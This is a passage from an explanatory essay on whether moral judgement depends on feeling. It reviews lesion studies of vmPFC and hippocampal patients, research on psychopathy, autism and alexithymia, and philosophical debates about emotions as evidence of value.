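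A study of people with damage to the hippocampus helps to test this explanation. The hippocampus is closely connected to the vmPFC and is essential for vivid memories and for imagining scenes. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of five men whose hippocampus had shrunk on both sides after an inflammation of the brain. Given the same 50 situations, they endorsed sacrificing one person to save others less often than 11 healthy men did. Their skin responses were stronger than the healthy men's, and they said they had decided by emotional instinct. The healthy men described a mixture of recoiling from the act, picturing what would follow and reconsidering who would benefit.

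The men with hippocampal damage had poor imagination but didn't accept the sacrifice more often, so poor imagination isn't enough to make people accept it. The vmPFC patients' answers probably have another cause, most plausibly a missing aversion to harm. The men with hippocampal damage also had plenty of feeling, but it was mostly about the victim because they could barely picture the people they might save. Feeling may help people weigh a harm, but not evenly if they can imagine only one side.

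One study had five patients and the other had six, so a few unusual individuals could have a large effect on either result. Other teams have since found the same pattern in vmPFC patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But researchers often don't know exactly what each patient has lost. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, point out that damage to the hippocampus or the vmPFC can also cut that region's connections to the rest of the brain. After a burst blood vessel, surgeons often insert a metal clip that rules out a detailed magnetic scan.

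### Do the patients judge worse?

The California Institute of Technology, where one of the researchers worked, announced the findings of Koenigs and colleagues under the headline *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows*. "Improve" is fair if the right answer in these dilemmas is always to save the larger number. Someone who thinks it wrong to smother a baby will say the damage made the patients' judgement worse. Studying more patients wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about ethics.

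Failed attempts to hurt someone leave less room for disagreement. Young and colleagues (2010), in *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent*, compared nine vmPFC patients with seven people who had other brain damage and eight healthy people. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with what she believes is a lethal dose, but someone has mislabelled the bottle and it contains only salt water. Most people condemn her severely. The vmPFC patients judged such failed attempts, including attempted murder, more permissible than the others did. Young and colleagues think these patients can still react to an actual injury, but not to something they have to infer, such as a wish to kill.

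Here the patients' verdicts do look worse, since picking up the wrong bottle hardly makes an attempted murderer less blameworthy. Their leniency also shows that vmPFC damage can affect judgement even when rules don't conflict. But these patients may have lost some of their ability to think about intentions, so the finding doesn't prove that a person must *feel* something about the nurse's intention to give it proper weight.

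### Damage before a child has learned the rules

EVR had already spent some 35 years learning how to treat people when he lost part of his vmPFC. In 1999 Damasio's group at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose brains had been damaged in infancy, before they could learn this. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both had broadly normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with attentive parents and well-adjusted siblings. From the age of three the girl hardly responded to punishment. As they grew up, both stole, lied and attacked people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse.

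Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. When asked about Heinz, they focused mostly on how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. The Iowa researchers had studied more than 25 adults whose brain damage occurred later in life, and said those patients seldom stole or became violent and mostly harmed themselves.

A study of patients with childhood damage can't separate the effects of the vmPFC from everything else that happened to the child. For example, *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes B.W., a boy with a malformed left vmPFC. His parents' answers to a questionnaire about callous and unemotional behaviour gave him a score of 9, while three of his siblings scored 1 each. He once crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench in revenge for having restrained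 him the day before. But B.W. also had epilepsy, and surgeons who later removed tissue to treat it found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, another region important for emotion.

Such damage doesn't always have this effect. Anderson and Tranel (2009) reviewed seven people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before birth or in roughly their first five years. Five had the expected combination of serious social problems and fairly normal intellect. The sixth had both social problems and wider intellectual ones, and the seventh had no significant impairment.

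The clearest comparison of early and late damage comes from *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014), a study of patients whose vmPFC damage dated from childhood or adolescence. The researchers also asked whether people would break a moral rule for their own benefit, which the dilemmas of sacrifice don't test. The patients with early damage were more likely than any other group to say yes. One of them thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014). Those injured before the age of five accepted self-serving violations most often, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured between 30 and 60 rejected them about as often as healthy people did.

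The early-damage patients still cared about others to some extent. They usually approved of breaking a lesser rule for someone else's sake, for example by lying to save people from physical harm. They seem to have had trouble mainly when another person's welfare conflicted with their own wishes.

This contrast supports the developmental claim, that people need feeling to learn morality, more than the operational claim, that they need it for each moral judgement. Adults who lose the emotional responses that the vmPFC supports still reject selfish harm, presumably because they learned long ago that it is wrong, just as someone who goes blind at 40 still knows that grass is green. If each judgement against selfish harm required those responses, an injury at 40 should disrupt such judgements as much as an injury at four.

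The feelings that matter for moral learning may be simple. When a child too young to reason about fairness snatches a toy, she sees the other child cry and hears her mother's anger. If neither bothers her, she has less reason to stop and may not learn why she should. B.W.'s parents noticed that he would repeat behaviour they had punished the day before. This evidence is compatible with Prinz's view that children could learn morality without empathy, but also with the view that they need it, since these patients also lacked empathy.

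Cases of early brain damage don't prove that people need feeling to learn morality. The patients may have had a general difficulty in learning from consequences, which caused other problems besides their moral ones. The person in Anderson and Tranel's group who developed normally doesn't disprove the claim either, because someone with no significant social impairment probably had ordinary feelings, produced by other parts of the brain. That case shows only that a child can sometimes develop normally without the damaged tissue.

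### Can someone judge sincerely and not be moved?

Philosophers became interested in these patients because of *motivational internalism*, the view that a sincere moral judgement always carries some motivation to act on it. The motivation may be weak, so an internalist can accept that the nurse judges she ought to tell the patient the truth and then loses her nerve, as long as she felt some pull towards telling him. If the separate claim that only feeling can move people is also true, nobody can sincerely judge something wrong without feeling, so internalism gives sentimentalists an important premise.

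Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) refute internalism, the view that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be motivated to some degree to act on it. Patients like EVR learned moral words in the normal way before their injury, and they still understand and apply them as other people do. Yet they often fail to act on what they say, and their skin doesn't respond to morally charged pictures as other people's does. Roskies concluded that they make genuine moral judgements without being motivated by them. An internalist could reply that the patients only repeat moral words they no longer mean, but would need a reason other than their lack of motivation. EVR could explain his answers and apply them to new cases, which is usually good evidence that someone means what he says.

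Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that internalism is mainly about what a person thinks *she herself* ought to do in her current situation. EVR's good answers were about imaginary people such as Heinz. Judging that Heinz should steal the drug doesn't require EVR to do anything, so his lack of motivation is not a counterexample. Nobody had shown that such patients conclude, when they have to choose, that they must do something and then feel no motivation to do it. They may instead fail to reach that conclusion, as EVR apparently did when he said he wouldn't know what to do.

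The evidence mostly favours Kennett and Fine on this point. EVR failed chiefly at planning and prudence, and the Iowa researchers didn't find that adults with this damage regularly acted against their moral views. A missing skin response is also poor evidence of missing motivation, since people often keep promises without sweating. To refute internalism, Roskies would need a patient who sincerely says "I ought to do this now" and has no inclination to do it. She has no such patient, although the patients with this damage make it easier to believe that one could exist.

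However, Kennett and Fine's reply limits how far internalism supports sentimentalism. If internalism applies only to a person's judgements about what she herself must do, the nurse could sincerely judge that a colleague on another ward was wrong to lie and be entirely unmoved. Internalism would then give no reason to think that this judgement, or EVR's judgement about Heinz, contained any feeling.

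## What do psychopathy, autism and alexithymia show about feeling and moral judgement?

People with psychopathy seem to have lacked some emotional responses since childhood, whereas patients like EVR lost theirs as adults. Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct. Clinicians usually score it from an interview and the person's records, using a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. North American researchers traditionally call someone a psychopath if they score 30 or more out of 40. People with high scores can usually hold a conversation, plan a fraud and say what the law forbids. But if moral judgement depends on feeling for others, we would expect them to judge differently from everyone else.

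### Hitting a child and talking in class

Suppose a teacher tells her class that anyone may talk during the lesson. A small child will usually say that talking is now all right. If the teacher also permits hitting, the child will usually say that hitting is still wrong. A rule is *authority-independent* if breaking it stays wrong whatever the person in charge says. Developmental psychologists, led by Elliot Turiel, built the *moral/conventional task* from questions like these. Researchers also ask how serious each act is and why it is wrong, and children tend to answer that hitting hurts people and that talking is against the rules. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can reliably tell moral rules from conventional ones.

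The psychologist James Blair thought children learn this difference from other people's distress. When a child hits someone who then cries, the crying upsets the child and makes her stop. After enough such experiences, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant in itself. A child who did not mind the crying would have only the teacher's word that hitting was wrong. Blair therefore predicted that psychopaths would judge hitting much as other people judge talking in class.

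In 1995 he tested ten psychopathic offenders and ten others in British high-security hospitals. The psychopathic men failed to separate the two kinds of rule, but in the opposite way from what he had predicted. They tended to say that everything was wrong, including talking in class, even if the teacher allowed it. They also mentioned the victim's pain less often than the others did when explaining why an act was wrong.

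Blair suggested that the psychopathic men insisted every rule mattered because they wanted to seem reformed and hoped to be released earlier. Levy points out that their answers could equally mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral. Blair's explanation also leaves unclear why the non-psychopathic offenders, who had the same reason to look reformed, still distinguished hitting from talking. Perhaps the psychopathic men tried harder to impress him, or perhaps they didn't know which rules a reformed man would treat as special. With only ten men in each group, a few unusual ones could also have produced the difference.

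Shaun Nichols used Blair's finding to support his theory that moral rules are norms backed by feeling. On this theory, the rule against hurting others is more than a convention because people also recoil from suffering. A psychopath would know the rule but lack that feeling.

If Nichols is right, feelings other than a dislike of suffering should have the same effect on a rule. He tested this with a story about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking from it. The guest harms nobody, yet most people said the spitting would be wrong even if the host had allowed it. They were more willing to let the host decide about harmless breaches of manners that weren't disgusting. Students who were less easily disgusted were also more willing to accept the spitting if the host allowed it. This is good evidence that feeling affects how people classify rules. But his theory makes the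 same prediction about psychopaths as Blair's, so the ten men's answers are a problem for both.

### Does the task measure moral understanding?

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues doubted that ordinary people treat rules against harm as independent of authority. In 2007 they asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Hardly anyone accepted the whipping when the story was set in the present, but about half did when it was set three hundred years ago, when whipping was legal and customary. People were also much more willing to accept brutal treatment of military trainees if the Pentagon had approved it.

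Some of these people may have meant that the officer was not much to blame, since he did what everyone around him thought normal. The researchers asked whether the whipping was "OK", which can mean excusable as well as justified. Even so, their results make it hard to claim that everyone who judges a harm by authority or custom has failed to understand morality.

Levy adds cases that don't need an experiment. Boxers waive their right not to be punched, so whether a blow is wrong can depend heavily on permission. Pinching someone hurts, but blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour is probably worse. Someone who thinks God's commands make acts right or wrong has a moral view, even though that view makes every rule depend on an authority. So the task tests only one part of moral understanding, which is whether someone treats certain familiar harms as most people do.

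### Later tests of psychopathic offenders

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to pick out that half, so they could not simply call every act wrong. Their total scores on a psychopathy checklist did not predict how well they did, although those who scored high on its emotional part did somewhat worse.

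Levy objects that this version tests something different. A prisoner who knows that half the acts belong in each category can succeed by working out what most people think. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers sinful without believing that eating them is a sin, and a psychopath might likewise know that people consider hitting wrong. Levy cites a study of young people in which those high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional rules, but could not reliably do so by judging whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. This is roughly what we would expect if they had learned the categories as the anthropologist does.

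This objection shows that the prisoners could have succeeded without holding moral beliefs, though they may still hold them. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules bind them if researchers asked the right questions and gave them no reason to make a good impression. That would be a useful test, but prisoners usually have something to gain from making a good impression. Gawronski and Ng describe a study that asked some American online workers for their own view of a dilemma and others for society's view. The results suggest that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both, which is some evidence against the idea that psychopathic people differ only in their private standards.

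In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave sacrificial dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a standard stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic offenders, who therefore seem to have been less emotionally reactive. Yet all three groups were more willing to divert a trolley than to push a man in front of it, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups' responses.

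However, the study included only 14 psychopathic men, so the researchers could have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas in which harming one person would help others, the psychopathic men were 20% to 40% more willing to cause the harm than the other groups. The second half of the paper's title also goes beyond the evidence, because the dilemmas measured what the men said they would do, not how much they cared.

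Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether the act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Scoring ten points higher on the emotional part of the questionnaire went with about 50% higher odds of saying they would. Tassy and colleagues suggested that earlier studies disagreed because some had asked about judgement and others about choice, and they thought Cima's had asked about judgement. But Cima and colleagues report that their Dutch study asked "Would you X?", so this can't explain why they found no difference. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a later study of criminal offenders, total checklist scores again had no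 meaningful link with moral decisions, although different parts of the checklist were linked to them in different ways.

In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some participants were offenders, and many were students or members of the public. The researchers counted an answer as unusual if it favoured sacrificing someone in a dilemma or reflected a low stage of reasoning on tests based on Kohlberg's.

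| Studies combined | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg-style reasoning | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Published studies | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 means that psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The true figure may be lower, because the unpublished studies found so little. Marshall and colleagues did not include the moral/conventional task, so their estimate does not directly test Blair's result. In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths published a systematic review of research that used Hare's checklist, and concluded that this research does not support the common belief that high scorers have no conscience.

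Even the small link with sacrificial dilemmas may not reflect a concern for the greater good. Cacace, Simons-Rudolph and Dubljević (2022), in *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, asked 825 students what mattered to them in deciding whether something was moral. Those with more psychopathic traits gave slightly less weight to whether an act caused happiness or suffering and to whether people had good or bad intentions. The relationships were weak, but utilitarians would have given more weight to happiness and suffering. This fits Kahane's view that a willingness to push the man is different from impartial concern for everyone.

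### Fear and what it is like for the victim

Most of these tests describe death or injury, and anyone can learn that killing is wrong. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) suspected that psychopathic people have more trouble judging acts that are wrong mainly because they frighten someone. They mention a psychopathic sex offender whom an interviewer asked why he felt nothing for his victims. He knew they were frightened but said he didn't really understand it, adding, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

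In the first of three studies, 40 people rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to another person, such as "You better watch your back." People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35. They also gave slightly less importance to harm on a separate questionnaire, but that correlation (−0.13) was not statistically significant. The other two studies used stories that varied whether the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Psychopathic traits were again more strongly related to judgements about fear than about injury. In the third study, people who were more lenient about frightening others also tended to use aggression more to get what they wanted.

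The first study had 40 people, so the gap between its two correlations could easily be due to chance. Larger samples also cast doubt on the idea that judgements about harm are intact. Marshall and colleagues combined studies that had used the same harm questionnaire and found that people with more psychopathic traits gave harm less importance, with a correlation of −0.26. This is nearly twice as strong as the link between psychopathic traits and unusual verdicts, so the traits may affect what people consider important more than they affect their verdicts.

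The sex offender probably knew that the law prohibits frightening people in the way he did. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* explains that the law in many jurisdictions distinguishes knowing this from *appreciating* that an act is wrong, but leaves "appreciation" vague. His remark suggests what failing to appreciate this might involve. He understood that his victims were afraid but didn't see why that counted against what he was doing. We have only his word for this, and a man explaining his crimes may have reasons to claim that he didn't understand why they were wrong.

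### Maibom on practical reason

The philosopher Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that a lack of empathy may not be psychopaths' main problem. She pointed out that they are also bad at practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). They often announce ambitious plans but take no steps toward them, and they damage their own interests as readily as other people's.

One experiment that supports this view is a card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues gave to prisoners in 1987. A player could turn over cards for money and stop whenever he liked, but the chance of losing rose with every ten cards. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing long after it had stopped paying. When the experimenters showed them their results and made them wait five seconds before the next card, they stopped at about the same point as the other prisoners. They seem to have been able to use the information but normally didn't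 pause to consider it.

Maibom connects this with Kant's test. To ask whether I could will that everyone lie as I am about to, I have to keep in mind what I am trying to achieve, what it depends on and what else I want. Someone who can't keep his other aims in mind during a card game is unlikely to manage this. So a rationalist can agree that psychopaths have a moral defect and say it is a defect of reason.

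This seems a fair answer to anyone who thinks that psychopathy by itself refutes rationalism. But poor practical reasoning does not usually make people callous. EVR planned his life very badly after his operation, and adults with similar damage still reject harming others for selfish reasons. A prisoner who keeps playing may also do so because losing doesn't bother him, in which case a lack of affect causes his poor reasoning. The effect of a five-second wait suggests that attention is involved, though both explanations could be true.

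Blair and Maibom both tried to explain why psychopaths make bad moral judgements, but later researchers have found only small differences between psychopaths' judgements and other people's. Both theories may explain psychopaths' behaviour better than their judgements.

### Reading minds and caring about people

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and often involves a strong preference for order and routine. It isn't a moral deficit. Philosophers who write about moral judgement are interested in it because some autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, and many of them are very conscientious.

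Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the box hasn't allowed for Sally's false belief. In 1996 Blair reported that autistic children distinguished moral rules from conventional ones whether or not they passed tests of this kind. So children apparently don't need to be good at working out what others believe in order to see that hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it.

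Blair also measured sweating in response to photographs of people in distress. Autistic children responded much as other children did, while psychopathic men responded less than other prisoners. In 2010 Alice Jones and colleagues found a similar contrast in boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could say what other people were thinking but reported caring less than other boys about people they might hurt. Autistic boys had more difficulty working out what others were thinking but reported caring as much as other boys did.

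Judgements about accidents also show a difference between autism and psychopathy. Suppose someone puts what she thinks is sugar into a friend's coffee, and it turns out to be poison. In one experiment, autistic adults blamed people like her more than other adults did, apparently because they gave less weight to the innocent belief. In another, psychopathic offenders found accidental harm more acceptable than other offenders did, perhaps because the injury bothered them less. Both studies were small, and the lenient verdict may not be wrong. But difficulty understanding what others think and lack of concern for them seem to have opposite effects on these verdicts, so it is a mistake to treat both as "a lack of empathy".

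### Kennett and McGeer on autistic conscience

In 2002 Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue, against Hume, that a person can be a moral agent without empathy. She drew on accounts of autistic people such as Temple Grandin, who told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she often felt like an anthropologist on Mars. Grandin had to work out from observation what many people pick up without trying. On Kennett's reading, autistic people may be unable to rely on empathy to tell them how to behave, but many want very much to do the right thing. They look for the reasons behind rules and want everyone to follow them consistently. Psychopaths are often good at reading people but don't care about such reasons. Kennett concluded, as Kant had, that moral agency depends on a concern to act on reasons.

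Victoria McGeer agreed in 2008 that autistic people are moral agents but denied that this supports Kant. She thinks their concern for rules comes from a passion for order, which matters to them partly because disorder distresses them. In her view, moral concern can have several emotional sources: some people are moved mainly by compassion, others by a concern for social standing or for an orderly world, and most of us by a mixture.

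McGeer seems right that affect is involved, since someone who becomes upset when others break a rule is not acting on reason alone. But Kennett can accept this, because Kant thought that respect for the moral law is a feeling. Kennett and McGeer disagree about whether reasons produce the feeling or the feeling makes the reasons matter, and accounts of a few people's lives can't settle that. A feeling can also motivate someone without supplying her conclusions. An accountant may be unable to rest until the books balance, for example, but she still finds the missing sum by arithmetic. Like Prinz's examples, the exchange between Kennett and McGeer therefore counts against the view that moral agency needs empathy, but it leaves open whether moral agency needs affect of some kind.

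Both philosophers also started from a picture of autism that now looks too simple. Grandin studied what frightens cattle, such as shadows and dangling chains, to design equipment that would not frighten them. This looks like concern for the animals as well as a love of order. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. A person who fails to notice what a stranger feels may care a great deal once she knows.

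### When people can't name their feelings

Some of the emotional difficulties that researchers once attributed to autism may be due to alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. Perhaps half of autistic people have it, and so do many people who aren't autistic. Someone with alexithymia may notice that her stomach is tight but not know whether she is angry, frightened or sad.

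Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, recruited 331 Italian speakers online. They filled in questionnaires on alexithymia and empathy, and rated from 1 to 7 how morally appropriate two acts were: pushing the man off the footbridge, and flipping a switch to divert toxic fumes from a hospital room with five patients into a room with one.

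People with more alexithymia found the push slightly more appropriate. Each extra point on the alexithymia scale, which runs from 20 to 100, raised the odds of a higher rating by 2.5%, so 20 extra points would raise them by about 64%. The link with the fumes case was a little weaker and just missed statistical significance. People with more alexithymia also reported less empathic concern, which statistically accounted for a small part of the link with pushing.

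Patil and Silani conclude that alexithymia reduces concern for the victim, and that this makes the harm seem more acceptable. But they measured everything at the same time, so they can't show what caused what. They also measured concern by asking participants how well statements about feeling protective toward others described them. People with alexithymia are, by definition, unsure what they feel, so some of them may have been more concerned than they realised.

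People with alexithymia also have feelings. In this study they reported more personal distress, such as going to pieces when someone needs help in an emergency. A nurse with alexithymia might be badly shaken by the patient's question about the spring and think only of getting out of the room. The study therefore can't show how people without affect would judge. At most, it suggests that being upset by someone's suffering doesn't make people unwilling to harm him unless they also care about him.

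### Good answers and bad conduct

If psychopathic people give nearly ordinary answers to moral questions, then people can learn what others call right and wrong without normal concern for them. A weaker claim about development, that people who lack concern from early on seldom come to treat others well, has more support. Children who are callous and show little guilt tend to have more severe and lasting conduct problems than other badly behaved children. This is better evidence than the crimes of adult psychopaths, because Hare's psychopathy checklist gives points for a criminal history, so high scorers are bound to have behaved worse on average.

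Soo Hyun Rhee and colleagues observed how toddlers reacted when someone seemed to be hurt, and followed them into adolescence. Those who had reacted with hostility, for instance by laughing at or hitting the person, were more likely to behave antisocially later, but those who had merely shown little concern were not. Toddlers vary a lot from day to day, so a short observation may have missed a lasting lack of concern. Even so, an ordinary lack of sympathy at two evidently does little lasting harm, and the link between early callousness and later cruelty may hold mainly for severe cases.

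The evidence for the operational claim is weaker for simple verdicts, which hardly vary with how much people feel for others. A defender of the constitutive claim can still reply that psychopaths say moral words without making moral judgements, and no test so far rules this out. But psychopaths' answers don't support the claim either, since people who judged sincerely without relying on emotion would give the same answers. The motivational claim fits psychopathy better, as long as it concerns caring about others. Psychopathic people have plenty of desires and feel anger, so they don't lack motives in general.

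Questionnaires also don't test much of what sound moral reasoning requires. Respondents read a description of the situation, including who will suffer, and answer yes or no. The nurse on the cancer ward is given no such description. A colleague who cared nothing for the patient might agree on a questionnaire that it is wrong to deceive the dying, and then answer the patient's question about the spring without noticing his hand on the bed rail.

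## Are moral feelings a guide to what is right or a source of error?

When the nurse notices the patient's hand on the bed rail, she may feel uneasy about the cheerful answer she was going to give him. She might take her unease as a sign that giving it would be wrong. Epistemic sentimentalists think that emotions are a basic source of moral knowledge, and that people are therefore often right to trust feelings like hers. Critics object that our feelings depend too much on who happens to be in front of us. Some add that natural selection gave us these feelings for reasons unrelated to what is right.

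### Emotions as perceptions of value

In *Seeing What to Do*, Döring (2007) imagines two friends looking at a gorilla in a zoo. Both think it is dangerous, but only one is afraid, because the other trusts the bars. Then the calm friend sees that the cage door is open. She would still say "The gorilla is dangerous", but now she feels the danger and is ready to act on it. Döring thinks her fear presents the danger to her in a new way, and doesn't just add a racing heart to her old belief. The example is an imperfect test, because the friend has also learned that the door is open.

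Döring calls emotions *affective perceptions*. Milona (2021) quotes her example of someone who feels indignant at the harsh punishment of a toddler. Feeling indignant means that the punishment seems unjust to them, much as a cat seems to be on the mat when we look at it. Döring argues that in both cases the experience can justify a belief directly, without our having to infer it from other beliefs.

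Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, lists what emotions have in common with sight and hearing. We can't simply decide to feel fear, just as we can't decide to see snow as orange. Both kinds of experience normally respond to what is around us, but both can be mistaken, as when someone fears a harmless spider. Both can also persist when we know they are mistaken. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. Similarly, someone may stay afraid of a tiger she knows is behind solid bars.

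If an emotion can resist a belief, it can also correct a mistaken one. Kauppinen's *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition* mentions Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to report Jim, an escaped slave, but lies to protect him because reporting him doesn't seem right. Huck learned his beliefs from people who owned slaves, and his feelings were a better guide. Although he is fictional, his case is realistic.

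Tappolet admits that emotions and sense experiences also differ. We have no sense organ for value, and fear depends on sight, memory or imagination to give it an object. Our moods, plans and culture affect our emotions much more than they affect our eyesight. She replies that some of these differences are shallower than they look and that the others are compatible with a broad notion of perception. The dispute is partly about what to call a perception. For moral knowledge, it matters more whether we become aware of value through the emotion or had already recognised it in some other way. *Are emotions perceptions of value?* (2013) argues that what an emotion feels like is compatible with the second possibility. Perhaps the nurse had already judged that a cheerful lie would cheat the patient, and her unease merely followed. She would then learn nothing new from her unease, just as someone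 who sets off a fire alarm after seeing the flames learns nothing new from the alarm.

Kauppinen argues that moral emotions can justify moral beliefs even if emotions aren't perceptions in the full sense. He starts from the principle that if something appears true to you, you have some justification for believing it, unless you have good reason to doubt the appearance. If you seem to see a bear in the woods, for example, you don't first have to prove that your eyes are reliable. He then argues that moral emotions are appearances of this kind. He gets angry at people who drive slowly in good weather, but doesn't expect anyone else to share his anger. When a driver cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share it, and would think less of them if they didn't. Kauppinen thinks that to be angry in this second way is for the act to appear wrong to you.

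He accepts that we often have good reason to doubt such appearances. People may be partial or swayed by how a case is described, and equally well-informed people may feel differently. He thinks most of these reasons disappear if a person gets the facts right and takes up Hume's common point of view before responding. So the nurse's unease would justify her belief much better if she had also imagined the conversation from the daughter's position.

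The principle may still be too permissive. A man who is disgusted by an interracial marriage may expect everyone to share his disgust, and the marriage appears wrong to him. Kauppinen can say that the man has not taken up the common point of view, so he has reason to doubt that appearance. That seems correct, but the man can't learn from his disgust that it is partial. He needs some other way to find out, and nothing so far shows that this must be another feeling.

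### Fitting, useful and polite feelings

Guilt can be useful when it makes a careless person more careful, even if she has done nothing wrong. Grief at a distant relative's funeral may be polite, even if the death was not a great loss. If emotions are to guide us to what is right, we need to distinguish accurate emotions from those that are merely good to have.

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the first kind of emotion *fitting*. In 2000 they named and described the moralistic fallacy, which is to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke can be funny even if we ought not to be amused by it. If a rich and generous friend would drop you at the first hint of envy, you have an excellent reason not to envy him, but his possessions are just as enviable. D'Arms and Jacobson add that an emotion can be the right one but too strong. Tappolet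 illustrates this with an example from the philosopher C. D. Broad, in which intense fear might suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow.

Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, imagines a dictator who will torture you unless you admire him, and who has a machine that detects faking. The threat gives you a very strong reason to admire him, even though he isn't admirable at all. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. One test for the right kind is whether you could admire someone *for* that reason. You can admire a woman for pulling a stranger out of a river, but the dictator's threat can only make you want to admire him, and perhaps take a pill that would make you do so.

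This test deals with threats and bribes, but not with most real disagreements. A nurse can feel guilty because a patient wept when she told him the truth, but she still has to find out whether making him weep was wrong. Tappolet says an emotion is fitting if its object really has the value the emotion presents it as having, and that the object has this value whatever anyone feels. This doesn't tell the nurse how to find out. D'Arms and Jacobson give human concerns a larger role. They think an object's connection with Josef Mengele, the doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz, really is a reason to be disgusted by it, because people care deeply about where things have been. They also allow us to criticise such concerns in the light of our other values. On either view, people have to discuss whether a feeling is fitting, and they do so by giving reasons.

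### Brady on looking for reasons

Brady's point that we can ask people why they are afraid, but not why they see a dog, leads to a more general objection. Suppose a colleague asks the nurse why she feels uneasy, and she says that the patient was gripping the rail and looked away as he asked. If these facts justify her unease, they also seem to justify the belief that a cheerful lie would be wrong, so the unease adds nothing to her case. Brady calls emotions "useful stand-ins" for such reasons. An emotion holds our attention on something and makes us look for the facts that would show whether the emotion was right.

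This describes much of moral life, and it explains why we should examine our moral feelings. Someone who feels vaguely guilty after a conversation tends to go over it until she finds the remark that caused the trouble or decides that there wasn't one.

But sometimes people look for the reasons and can't find them. On Railton's account, an experienced nurse may be unable to recall the patients who taught her to feel uneasy. Her unease is then her only access to evidence she once had, so it does more than direct her attention. Brady can say that the earlier cases still justify her judgment. We could say the same of a man who remembers that his passport is in the drawer but has forgotten seeing it there. He still has good reason to look there. In the same way, a feeling can be good evidence without being the foundation of moral knowledge. This supports only a weak form of the epistemic claim,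 because another nurse who kept careful notes on the same patients might reach the same conclusion by reading them.

### The girl on the waiting list

Even if feeling is evidence, it may be poor evidence. The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up whatever we point it at and leaves everything else dark. He gives the example of a girl who becomes terribly ill because of a faulty vaccine. Anyone who sees her suffer will want to stop the vaccination programme. If stopping it would cause a dozen other children to die, nobody can feel for them, because nobody knows who they will be. *Empathy and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2016) quotes Bloom's description of empathy as "parochial, narrow-minded, and innumerate". *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2013) lists similar complaints from Prinz, including that we feel more for people who are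 close to us, in our own group or cute, and that others can easily manipulate these feelings.

In the experiment that critics cite most often, from 1995, Daniel Batson and colleagues played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for a treatment that would make her remaining life much better. (Neither Sheri nor the charity was real.) The researchers asked some students to stay objective as they listened and others to imagine how Sheri felt. The students could then move her to the front of the list. They knew that this would make other children wait longer, including some who were in greater need or had applied earlier. Of the students who had imagined her feelings, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective.

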